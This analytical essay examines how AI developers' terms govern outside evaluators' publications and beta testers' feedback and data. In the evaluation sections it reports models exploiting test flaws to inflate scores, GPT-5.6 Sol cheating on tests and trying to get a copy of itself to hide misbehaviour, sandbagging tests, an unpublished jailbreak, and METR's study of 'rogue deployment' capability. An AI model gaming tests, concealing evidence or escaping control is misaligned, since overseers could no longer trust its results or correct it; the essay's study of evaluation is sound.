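Anthropic's commercial terms, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, forbid customers from using its services to build competing products, reselling the services without approval, or reverse engineering or duplicating them. That list doesn't mention benchmarks. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have a separate section on betas and override the main terms if the two conflict, so a beta tester should read that section before publishing a score. Users of Microsoft previews should likewise check Microsoft's own terms, because its competitors' terms don't show what Microsoft allows.

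### Developers' reasons and the risk of suppression

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidentiality is a serious concern because an evaluator who has read a model's reasoning or seen unpublished test results could accidentally reveal a trade secret, and OpenAI couldn't make it secret again. But OpenAI could prevent this by removing the secret details and letting the evaluator publish the rest.

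The concern about accuracy is also reasonable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded in some cases by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

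Mistakes can also make a model look weaker than it is. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, results improved by up to 59% when the institute let models process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million. A developer that knows its model well might notice in a draft that the token limit was too low, and a right to comment is enough to let it say so.

Developers have a reason to delay publication while a product is unfinished. AWS warns that its betas may contain bugs and harmful components, and Google warned of inaccurate or offensive outputs in its 2023 preview terms. A review that criticises a fault could mislead buyers if the developer fixes it before launch. An embargo until launch would mostly solve this problem, especially if the reviewer stated which version they had tested.

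Some results could also help people misuse a model. Under its sharing policy, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Publishing the method could help attackers, but OpenAI has described the finding without giving the method, so removing dangerous details can be enough.

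None of these reasons justifies blocking a report that is accurate, free of secrets and safe to publish. The best argument for an approval right is that developers may share more if they have the final say over publication. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to models' reasoning since GPT-5, and an evaluator that could publish freely but lacked this access might learn less. Whether OpenAI would reduce access if it lost its approval right is unknown.

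The objection to an approval right is that it lets the company selling the model suppress bad news about it. The company can refuse to approve a critical paper, or delay approval until most customers have chosen a model. An evaluator that hopes for access to the next model might also soften its criticism before OpenAI sees the draft.

OpenAI publishes some unwelcome test results. Its playbook reports that Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately perform badly when high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which made the good result less reassuring.

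But OpenAI names reports that it cleared and none that it refused or changed, so outsiders can't tell how often it has done either. The playbook also recommends that evaluators disclose their tasks, budgets, methods and validity checks, subject to security and confidentiality. It doesn't recommend disclosing whether the developer could have blocked the report.

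## What outside evaluators have agreed to and obtained

METR has disclosed a good deal about its terms with developers. Since August 2025, it has often opened its reports with a note on what the developer could do to the text. These notes are METR's descriptions of its agreements, but they link particular terms to a named developer, model and date.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their makers' involvement. METR has also written about whole companies and reviewed a developer's own risk reports. The terms have varied widely:

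| Subject | Published | Developer's control over what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | March 2023 | METR had no right to disclose findings outside the companies |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| AI agents inside four companies | May 2026 | Each company could withhold its non-public information or leave early, but none could block the report |
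| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text |
| The pace of AI research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

### The 2023 pilots

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. It later corrected people who thought it had "audited" either model.

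The pilots took place under NDAs, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. METR could have found a serious danger, told only the developer, and met every obligation it had, whereas a company's financial auditor has to report even bad news to shareholders. There was also no formal expectation that METR's findings would affect the decision to release a model.

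METR, then a team at ARC, did not have the access it thought a proper evaluation needed. OpenAI let ARC use several early versions of GPT-4 but not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose). ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI disclosed these limits in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model.

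METR published a report on the pilots in March 2023, so the NDAs didn't keep everything secret. But without a right to disclose its findings, METR would have needed the companies' consent to publish anything confidential.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 reports

METR published its report on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR disclosed that it had worked under "a standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed approval, which includes its earlier reports on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3.

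Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later described on the forum LessWrong what the GPT-5 report left out. The redactions included:

- further details and specific wording from the "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to answer;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

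According to Sato, none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The redactions still made the conclusions harder for outsiders to check. METR relied on the assurances without verifying them, so their exact wording matters. METR summarized the assurances for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by writing that OpenAI knew of no evidence that would "directly contradict" METR's core results. A company could truthfully say this while holding evidence that casts indirect doubt on those results. Only someone who had read the full answer would know whether OpenAI had qualified it.

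METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on 19 November 2025, also needed OpenAI's approval. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or made any other changes it considered problematic.

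According to the same footnote, OpenAI would have had "the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on access that had since become public.

Two of the report's estimates illustrate when METR would need OpenAI's approval to publish. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. Once OpenAI had released the model, METR could presumably publish this kind of estimate without approval, because it could run the same test on the public version. METR also argued that this task length would stay below 20 hours for OpenAI's models over the next six months. It had made a key assumption behind this limit before OpenAI shared anything relevant, but confidential information from OpenAI later made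 it more confident. OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion that relied on that information.

The informal understanding would have been hard to enforce. If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion because it was embarrassing, METR could have complained that this broke the understanding, but the contract would have supported OpenAI. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it thought the arrangement was a good step and that it was reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets.

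METR also had little time to dispute any redactions. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected that version, and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November. An evaluator that objects to a redaction on this schedule may have to choose between accepting it and missing the launch.

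METR's account is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding in these two cases, because METR volunteered details that make its work look less independent. But readers see such details only when OpenAI has approved the report containing them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms in 2026 for a study of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

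Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.

This arrangement partly tests the argument that developers share more when they have the final say. All four companies, including OpenAI, gave it up, and METR described its access to non-public information as more direct than in previous outside evaluations. But each company still controlled the disclosure of its own secrets. The pilot therefore suggests that developers will share a great deal without a right to approve the whole report, but it doesn't show that they would do so without any control over disclosure.

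METR acknowledged weaknesses in these terms, including that a company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. If it read in its private report that METR thought its monitoring was poor, it couldn't make METR rewrite the public report, but it could leave and keep its own case out of it. The public report names the four companies that stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

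The exit option could influence METR even if no company used it. An evaluator that wants four companies in its report has a reason to avoid upsetting any of them before that company has approved its information. METR offered the option partly to protect its working relationships, and companies may well have been more willing to join an untested process because they could leave quietly.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. In its redaction summary statement, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR judged importance itself and called that judgment subjective. It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, without any note in the text.

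One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This arrangement is close to an ordinary right to comment, with a deadline so that a slow reply would not delay the report.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. A careful editor might cut such claims from any report, but METR's explanation doesn't show whether it held criticism to a higher standard than praise. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgment calls, including its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so a customer or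 regulator can't easily use the report to tell which was safest.

A commenter on METR's Substack post argued that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations. That seems right for a voluntary scheme, since a dissatisfied company can decline the next study. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

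### Reports on single models since May 2026

The new terms did not apply to METR's next report on an OpenAI model. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve the report. METR repeated that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI about the purpose of the review and that OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions.

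METR doesn't explain why OpenAI kept an approval right for the GPT-5.6 Sol report after accepting the Frontier Risk Report without one in May. One possible reason is that the earlier report covered four companies and wasn't tied to a product, while the later one judged one company's new model. OpenAI may also have simply used its existing contract.

OpenAI approved a METR report on GPT-5.6 Sol that contained unfavorable findings, which a developer using its approval right to protect its image might have objected to. METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating on its software tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success, but warned that neither figure was reliable.

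METR was even able to mention internal incidents that only OpenAI had seen, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about these incidents and could have kept them out of the report, since the information was presumably not public. Their inclusion is some of the best public evidence that OpenAI reviewed the report to protect confidential information and not its reputation, though it comes from a single report.

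For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary, Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card on 22 September 2026. Readers can't tell from that text which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

The summary was also narrow. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, used five tasks, and looked at whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

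Readers could easily miss this limit. Anthropic concluded in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and added that external testing had produced consistent findings. It doesn't name the tester there. If it meant METR, the sentence is compatible with METR's summary, but someone who read only the system card's opening pages might think METR had checked Anthropic's conclusion directly.

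### Reviewing what a developer redacts

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For these, Anthropic showed METR material that it planned to withhold from the public, so METR could judge the redactions as well as the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 autonomously taking actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. With both drafts, METR could see whether the public version left out anything that weakened that argument.

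Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) covered the public redactions in its review. METR published two versions of the review, one covering Anthropic's report as it stood on 11 February 2026. Both have an appendix describing how the versions differ. Readers of the Claude Opus 5.5 summary had no such record of changes.

A developer can withhold evidence without redacting anything. For METR's updated review of another Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

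An outside reviewer can say whether Anthropic was justified in redacting a paragraph about an internal test, but if Anthropic never wrote the paragraph, a statement that the report contains no important redactions would still be true. METR partly dealt with this problem by trying to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its own conclusions. It had also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, so it knew a good deal that the public didn't.

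### Working inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with far more access than evaluators get for an ordinary model test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, described the access as similar to an employee's.

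Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. Read literally, this covers much more than trade secrets. For example, Anthropic could redact an employee's remark in an interview that the company was moving too fast, even if the remark were of no use to a competitor. Anthropic described the purpose of the redactions more narrowly, as removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

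METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR attributes these terms to its published approach to transparency, dated 14 October 2026, which is part of its current policy on projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. The policy doesn't seem to have replaced every older kind of agreement, since METR had accepted OpenAI's approval right only four months earlier.

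METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but METR said that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

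Readers learn much more from this than from the statement in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR assured them that nothing important was missing unless it said so. Although Anthropic could hide the evidence here, it could not hide that it had done so, and readers learn that a great deal is missing, roughly what it concerns, and that the conclusions depend on it.

The redacted evidence is still missing, though, and other experts might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. An outside statistician can check the analysis of public test scores, but would have to trust METR's judgment on the rest or find other evidence.

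Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day and under the same redaction terms, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR might have published the same disagreement if Anthropic had held an approval right like OpenAI's, but readers would have had less reason to assume that METR was free to do so.

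### Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio

Much less is public about other evaluators' terms. OpenAI reviewed Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 before they were published. OpenAI mentions SecureBio, which tests whether models could help with dangerous biology, only in connection with a virology benchmark used in the outside testing of GPT-5.

Outside evaluators do not seem to have always needed OpenAI's approval for their reports. METR published a report covering o1 in January 2025 and later said that none of its reports before GPT-5 had needed approval. Apollo may have accepted stricter terms for o1, or OpenAI may have reviewed Apollo's report without having the power to block it. OpenAI's account of its review is consistent with either possibility.

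Irregular's GPT-5 assessment is a closer match for METR's GPT-5 report, since both covered the same model and OpenAI reviewed both. OpenAI therefore probably had a right to approve Irregular's assessment, but these similarities don't show whether Irregular had METR's informal understanding about the purpose of the review or whether OpenAI removed anything.

SecureBio's position could also be different. An evaluator that supplies a benchmark may never publish its own report, because the developer can put the score in its system card. The developer then controls the text from the start and does not need an approval right.

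### Government testers

Governments can negotiate from a stronger position than a nonprofit, but their agreements are harder to assess. OpenAI's post on outside testing doesn't give the terms of its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute, including whether either body needs OpenAI's approval to publish and how long before a launch they get access.

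METR is partnering with the UK institute and has a contract to give the European AI Office technical assistance on loss-of-control risks. Neither relationship by itself entitles METR to pass on what a developer has told it under an NDA, so a government that wants that information may have to get it from the developer.

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

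Lawfare's analysis nevertheless treats the result as a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After these events, a developer might doubt that it could safely refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme. No private evaluator has comparable power. METR can decline to sign off on a summary, but it can't keep a model off the market.

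The public knows little about what developers get in return. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A Freedom of Information Act request might not produce the full agreements either, because the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until the government or a developer publishes the terms, outsiders can't tell whether officials are allowed to publish a critical finding, share it with the UK institute, or confirm that they tested a particular model.

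## Who owns the feedback

Along with opinions, a tester may send the developer a feature design, a script, or a set of test prompts that took weeks to write. The tester may want to reuse that work for another client or on a rival developer's model. Whether they can depends partly on who owns the work.

### Assignments and licences

A developer can obtain rights in feedback in three main ways:

- Under an assignment, the developer becomes the owner. It can use the feedback, sell it and stop others from using it, and the tester needs permission to use the same material again.
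- Under an exclusive licence, the tester remains the owner, but only the developer may use the feedback. If the licence is also permanent and irrevocable, the tester is hardly better off than under an assignment.
- Under a non-exclusive licence, the developer may use the feedback and so may the tester, who can also offer it to the developer's competitors.

These rights cover less than testers might fear, because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If a tester suggests that an email assistant should warn users before it writes to anyone outside their company, an assignment gives the developer the text of the suggestion, but copyright doesn't stop the tester from building a similar warning. A patent could stop the tester if the idea qualified for one and the developer obtained it, and so could the tester's duty of confidentiality. Copyright matters more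 for a script or a long set of prompts, whose value is mostly in the wording.

### Google's and Intrinsic's tester agreements

Google Workspace's terms give Google ownership of "anything you choose to submit", apart from software that the tester develops. This covers more than comments and survey answers. On a literal reading, a consultant who attaches her own training slides to a bug report would give Google ownership of the slides. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but sending a mock-up would be safer.

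Ownership can't always be transferred this way. German law, for example, generally doesn't let authors transfer their copyright during their lifetime, only license it. In such cases, Google can choose to receive a transfer of all the tester's rights, an exclusive and irrevocable worldwide licence, or any other reasonable rights. The tester also appoints Google to act on their behalf to secure these rights, so Google could presumably sign the documents if the tester didn't respond.

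Google Workspace testers also waive their moral rights, which are an author's rights to be credited for a work and to object to distortions of it. In many countries, authors keep these rights even after selling the copyright. US law grants few of them outside visual art, so the waiver matters mainly to testers elsewhere. In France, where authors can't sign these rights away, the waiver may have little effect. Testers who notify Google and follow its instructions are exempt, but the agreement doesn't specify those instructions.

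Testers own the software they develop to work with Google's products, but if they submit materials to Google, it has an unlimited right to post them on its websites. A tester who sends Google the source code of an add-on still owns the code, but Google could publish it, which would let competitors read it and destroy any trade secret in it. The agreement doesn't expressly let Google build the code into its own products.

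Intrinsic has similar terms for feedback, with an assignment, an exclusive licence as the fallback and a waiver of moral rights. But it takes more rights over testers' software. Intrinsic and its affiliates get a permanent, non-exclusive licence to use, modify and distribute any "test application" in order to improve Intrinsic's products. If an engineering firm writes a program that makes a robot arm sort machine parts, the firm can still sell the program, but Intrinsic can put a modified copy in its next release, where the firm's competitors can use it. The licence covers applications that the tester never submitted, although the terms don't expressly require testers to hand over their code.

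Business customers who test products under the Google Cloud Pre-General Availability Program Agreement give up less. The agreement's feedback section applies only to customers who accept Google's invitation to join its user research programme. Google may use these customers' suggestions, survey answers and recorded interviews to develop and improve its products, but it doesn't own them. A customer could make the same suggestion to another cloud provider, as long as the customer didn't reveal Google's confidential information.

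Google must treat this feedback as confidential, and it can't publicly display feedback that identifies a user unless both the user and the customer consent in writing. Users can withdraw from the research and ask Google to delete their personal data. An employee who regretted a recorded interview could do this, although Google could presumably still act on what it had learned.

The customer owns the software it develops during the test, and Google gets no licence to it comparable to Intrinsic's. The feedback section doesn't apply if a customer outside the research programme emails a suggestion to a Google engineer. That customer would have to check its main agreement.

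### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI and Anthropic don't take ownership of feedback under their standard business terms. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets the company "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". ConductAtlas reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and its *Feedback License Grant* shows the same wording in July. The clause doesn't transfer ownership or stop customers from using their own suggestions, although ConductAtlas at one point describes it as an assignment. OpenAI's service terms add no feedback rule for betas, so this clause also applies to business customers who test them, unless they have signed something else.

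Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow Anthropic to use feedback "at its own risk and without obligation to Customer". Intrinsic, by contrast, makes testers cover claims that their feedback infringes someone else's rights. But Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic against claims over their inputs "or other data provided by Customer", which could include feedback. Anthropic's two provisions are hard to reconcile if a customer's suggestion contains another company's code.

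Anthropic has no separate feedback clause for betas either. But it may set additional terms for programmes that give selected customers access to particular models, and it shows customers these terms before they join. The additional terms could include another feedback clause.

Anthropic's consumer terms define feedback more broadly. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the related conversation as part of the feedback, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas. Anthropic may use feedback however it chooses, so rating an answer can extend that right to the user's prompts.

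Microsoft updated its preview terms for Azure, its cloud business, in November 2026. Customers may use early-access previews only to test them internally and give Microsoft feedback, but the terms don't address who owns that feedback. The answer depends on the customer's other agreements with Microsoft, which may differ:

- In preview terms for server operating systems, Microsoft gets the right to use, share and commercialise feedback without charge.
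- Law Insider's *Common use of Suggestions and Feedback Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from custom Microsoft business agreements under which each side may use the other's feedback for any purpose but can't reveal its source without consent.

Under terms quoted by ConductAtlas, xAI's users assign it all rights in their feedback. Meta takes only a licence to feedback on its Llama models, though that licence is permanent and irrevocable.

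| Terms | Developer's rights in feedback | Tester's software |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Ownership, or an exclusive licence or other rights where ownership can't pass | Tester owns it, but Google may post what the tester submits |
| Intrinsic | Ownership, or an exclusive licence where ownership can't pass | Intrinsic gets a non-exclusive licence |
| Google Cloud pre-release programme | Use for improving products, within confidentiality and privacy limits | Customer owns it |
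| OpenAI Services Agreement | Unrestricted use | No transfer to OpenAI |
| Anthropic commercial terms | Use at Anthropic's own risk | No transfer to Anthropic |
| Microsoft server previews | Use, sharing and commercialisation | Not in the published excerpt |

### One suggestion and 200 prompts

Suppose an accountant with her own firm tests an unreleased spreadsheet assistant. She suggests that it flag formulas that add amounts in different currencies. She also emails the developer 200 prompts she wrote to check whether the assistant catches common bookkeeping errors. The prompts are original enough for copyright protection, and she has signed no other agreement that affects them.

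| Use | Google Workspace agreement | OpenAI Services Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds the currency warning | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant builds the warning into her own software | Copyright allows it, but confidentiality may not | Yes |
| Developer runs the prompts on later models | Yes | Probably |
| Accountant runs the prompts on a rival's model | Only with Google's permission | Yes |
| Accountant sells the prompts | Only with Google's permission | Yes |

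Under the Google Workspace agreement, Google owns the prompts even if she wrote them before she joined, because the clause covers whatever she submits. Her right to build the currency warning is less clear. Her feedback is confidential, and she may use Google's confidential information only to evaluate its products. She could argue that the agreement exempts information she knew before receiving it from Google. An old email describing the idea would help her, but her case would be weaker if she had the idea while using the assistant.

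The format of her submission could also change who owns it. If she built the prompts into a small program that sent them to the assistant and marked its answers, she could argue that she owned the program, including the prompts, because it was software she had developed. Google could then post it on its websites, however.

If her firm tests the product under the OpenAI Services Agreement, the firm can reuse both the idea and the prompts, provided that it doesn't disclose anything confidential about the beta. OpenAI can probably use the prompts too, but two clauses seem to conflict. When the firm runs the prompts through the product, they are "Customer Content", which OpenAI has agreed not to use to improve its services unless the customer explicitly consents. When the firm emails the same prompts with its comments, they also seem to be feedback, which OpenAI may use without restriction.

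OpenAI could argue that sending the prompts as feedback counts as explicit agreement, and the firm could reply that it sent them only to explain a fault. ConductAtlas warns that the agreement's confidentiality section doesn't appear to limit OpenAI's use of feedback. So a firm that doesn't want OpenAI to use its prompts in its own testing should say so in the email or leave the prompts out.

### The work product of outside evaluators

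An outside evaluator's tests may be its most valuable property, because it can run them on models from many developers. The research clause in the contract excerpts from OpenAI lets the evaluator use its work product, meaning what it creates or discovers, for noncommercial research. The evaluator "retains, or OpenAI licenses back", this right.

OpenAI seems to have worded this to cover two kinds of contract. An evaluator that owns the work keeps the right to use it for research, and one that has assigned the work to OpenAI gets a licence back for the same purposes. The excerpts don't include the clause that decides ownership or the full definition of work product.

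Ownership might make little practical difference to the evaluator. For example, the evaluator might write 300 hacking tasks for OpenAI and then want to use them in paid work for Anthropic. If OpenAI owns the tasks, the research licence doesn't cover this commercial use. Even if the evaluator owns them, OpenAI's confidentiality clause lets it use them only to perform services for OpenAI.

The evaluator would have a better claim to tests it created before the contract. The confidentiality clause exempts information the evaluator can show it already had, but this doesn't settle who owns any improvements it makes during the work. An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by listing its existing tests in the contract and stating that it keeps ownership of them.

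METR has run its task-length test on models from several developers, so it must have the right to reuse at least that test, but its contracts aren't public. An evaluator without that right would have to write new tasks for each developer, which would make its results harder to compare.

### What testers promise about their feedback

Most of these terms make feedback voluntary. Google Workspace doesn't require any, and Anthropic leaves the decision to the customer's "sole discretion". Google Labs applicants, however, promise to give constructive feedback. Microsoft lists feedback as one of the permitted purposes of an early-access preview, but its Azure terms don't set a minimum amount.

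Google Workspace requires feedback to be truthful, accurate and only from the tester. Testers may therefore be as critical as they like, but they shouldn't present a colleague's suggestion as their own or have another chatbot write their survey answers. Intrinsic also requires feedback to be truthful and to come only from the tester, and it forbids including anyone else's confidential information. A tester who pastes a client's unpublished factory plans into a bug report would breach this rule.

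A Microsoft licence for technical documentation goes further by barring customers from submitting feedback that they have reason to believe is subject to someone else's patent or copyright claim. It also bars feedback submitted under licence terms that would impose requirements on Microsoft products that incorporate it, as some open-source licences do.

Testers can easily break rules on feedback ownership by accident. Many employment contracts give the employer ownership of ideas that employees develop at work. An employee who joins a tester programme as an individual and suggests a feature based on their job may be assigning an idea that belongs to their employer.

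### Whether developers need such broad rights

Developers have good reason to want a clear right to use feedback. A company may already be working on a feature when a dozen testers suggest it, and each of them might later believe the company took their idea. In California, whose law governs the Google Workspace and Intrinsic agreements, someone who submits an idea can sometimes claim payment under an implied contract, even though copyright doesn't protect the idea. A feedback clause makes such a claim much harder to bring. It also means the developer won't have to remove a feature from a finished product because a tester changes their mind.

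Microsoft's documentation licence requires people who give feedback to grant third parties any patent rights their products need to connect to the parts of Microsoft's product that incorporate the feedback. Without this term, a tester could let Microsoft use a patented idea and then demand payment from everyone whose software connects to the feature that uses it.

But a non-exclusive licence can deal with all of these problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to manage with one. An assignment mainly adds the power to exclude others. This could matter if a tester helped to invent something patentable. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can normally license it without the others' consent, so a tester who kept their share could license the invention to the developer's main competitor. That is a reasonable argument for taking ownership of inventions, but it isn't a reason for Google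 Workspace to own a tester's spreadsheet or test prompts.

Broad clauses also discourage the people whose feedback is most useful. A specialist who has spent a month writing difficult test questions has little reason to give them to a developer that will own them, especially without pay. The specialist could withhold the questions and only describe the model's mistakes, but the developer would then find it harder to reproduce and fix them.

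## What the developer may do with prompts, outputs and uploaded files

Testers can choose whether to give feedback, but they can't use a model without sending it data. Test data (a tester's prompts and files, and the model's outputs) is often more sensitive than a survey answer because the best way to test an assistant is to give it real work.

Suppose a company uploads a spreadsheet of late deliveries to a preview and asks for a summary. Its contract might let the developer use the spreadsheet in up to six ways:

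- Running the service: the developer processes the spreadsheet to produce the summary.
- Checking for abuse: automated systems scan the request for signs of misuse.
- Human review: an employee reads the request, perhaps because a scan flagged it.
- Diagnosing faults: engineers work out why the summary gave the wrong total.
- Improving products: the developer uses the request to plan features or test later versions.
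- Training models: the developer adjusts a model using the request, and traces of the spreadsheet could appear in later answers.

A developer's promise not to use data in one way doesn't rule out other uses. A developer that promises not to train on an uploaded spreadsheet might still store it for a month and let an employee read it. The word to look for is "improve", which is broad enough to include training unless the contract excludes training.

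### Why previews can have looser terms

A developer expects an unfinished product to fail and needs examples of the failures. It may not yet have tools to delete one customer's data or keep that data in one country. Auditors may not have examined the product either. OpenAI, for example, warns in its business agreement that betas have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services.

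These are reasons for weaker guarantees on security and deletion, but they don't require a developer to take broader rights to use the data. OpenAI and Anthropic currently don't take such rights under their standard business terms.

| Company | Default for released business products | Previews and betas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement | Same default |
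| Anthropic | "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services" | Same default |
| Google Cloud | Google handles data under the main agreement and its data processing addendum | Google may use data to improve products under its programme agreement or the Gemini opt-in |

The OpenAI wording comes from the May 2025 version of its agreement, and ConductAtlas quotes the Anthropic wording from terms dated June 2025. Both companies' more recent technical documentation has the same default for training. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out training on retained data without the customer's express permission.

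Under a September 2024 copy of OpenAI's service terms, content given to betas "may be used to improve the Services". The service terms prevailed over the customer's main agreement if the two conflicted, so a business could lose its normal protection against such use by trying a beta. OpenAI had removed the sentence about using beta content by November 2026, but it still doesn't guarantee that content in a beta will be secure.

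Anthropic's section on betas adds no right to use customers' data. A business can allow training by changing a setting to join the Development Partner Program.

For consumers, by contrast, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives joining its Trusted Tester Program as an example of explicitly opting in to training. Someone who has turned off training in their account settings could therefore agree to it again by becoming a tester. Anthropic also keeps conversations for up to five years if users rate them.

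### Google Cloud's programme agreement

Under its Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, Google Cloud may use test data, including personal data, to "provide, test, analyze, develop and improve" the test product and any Google products used with it. The agreement doesn't mention training, but "develop and improve" could easily cover it.

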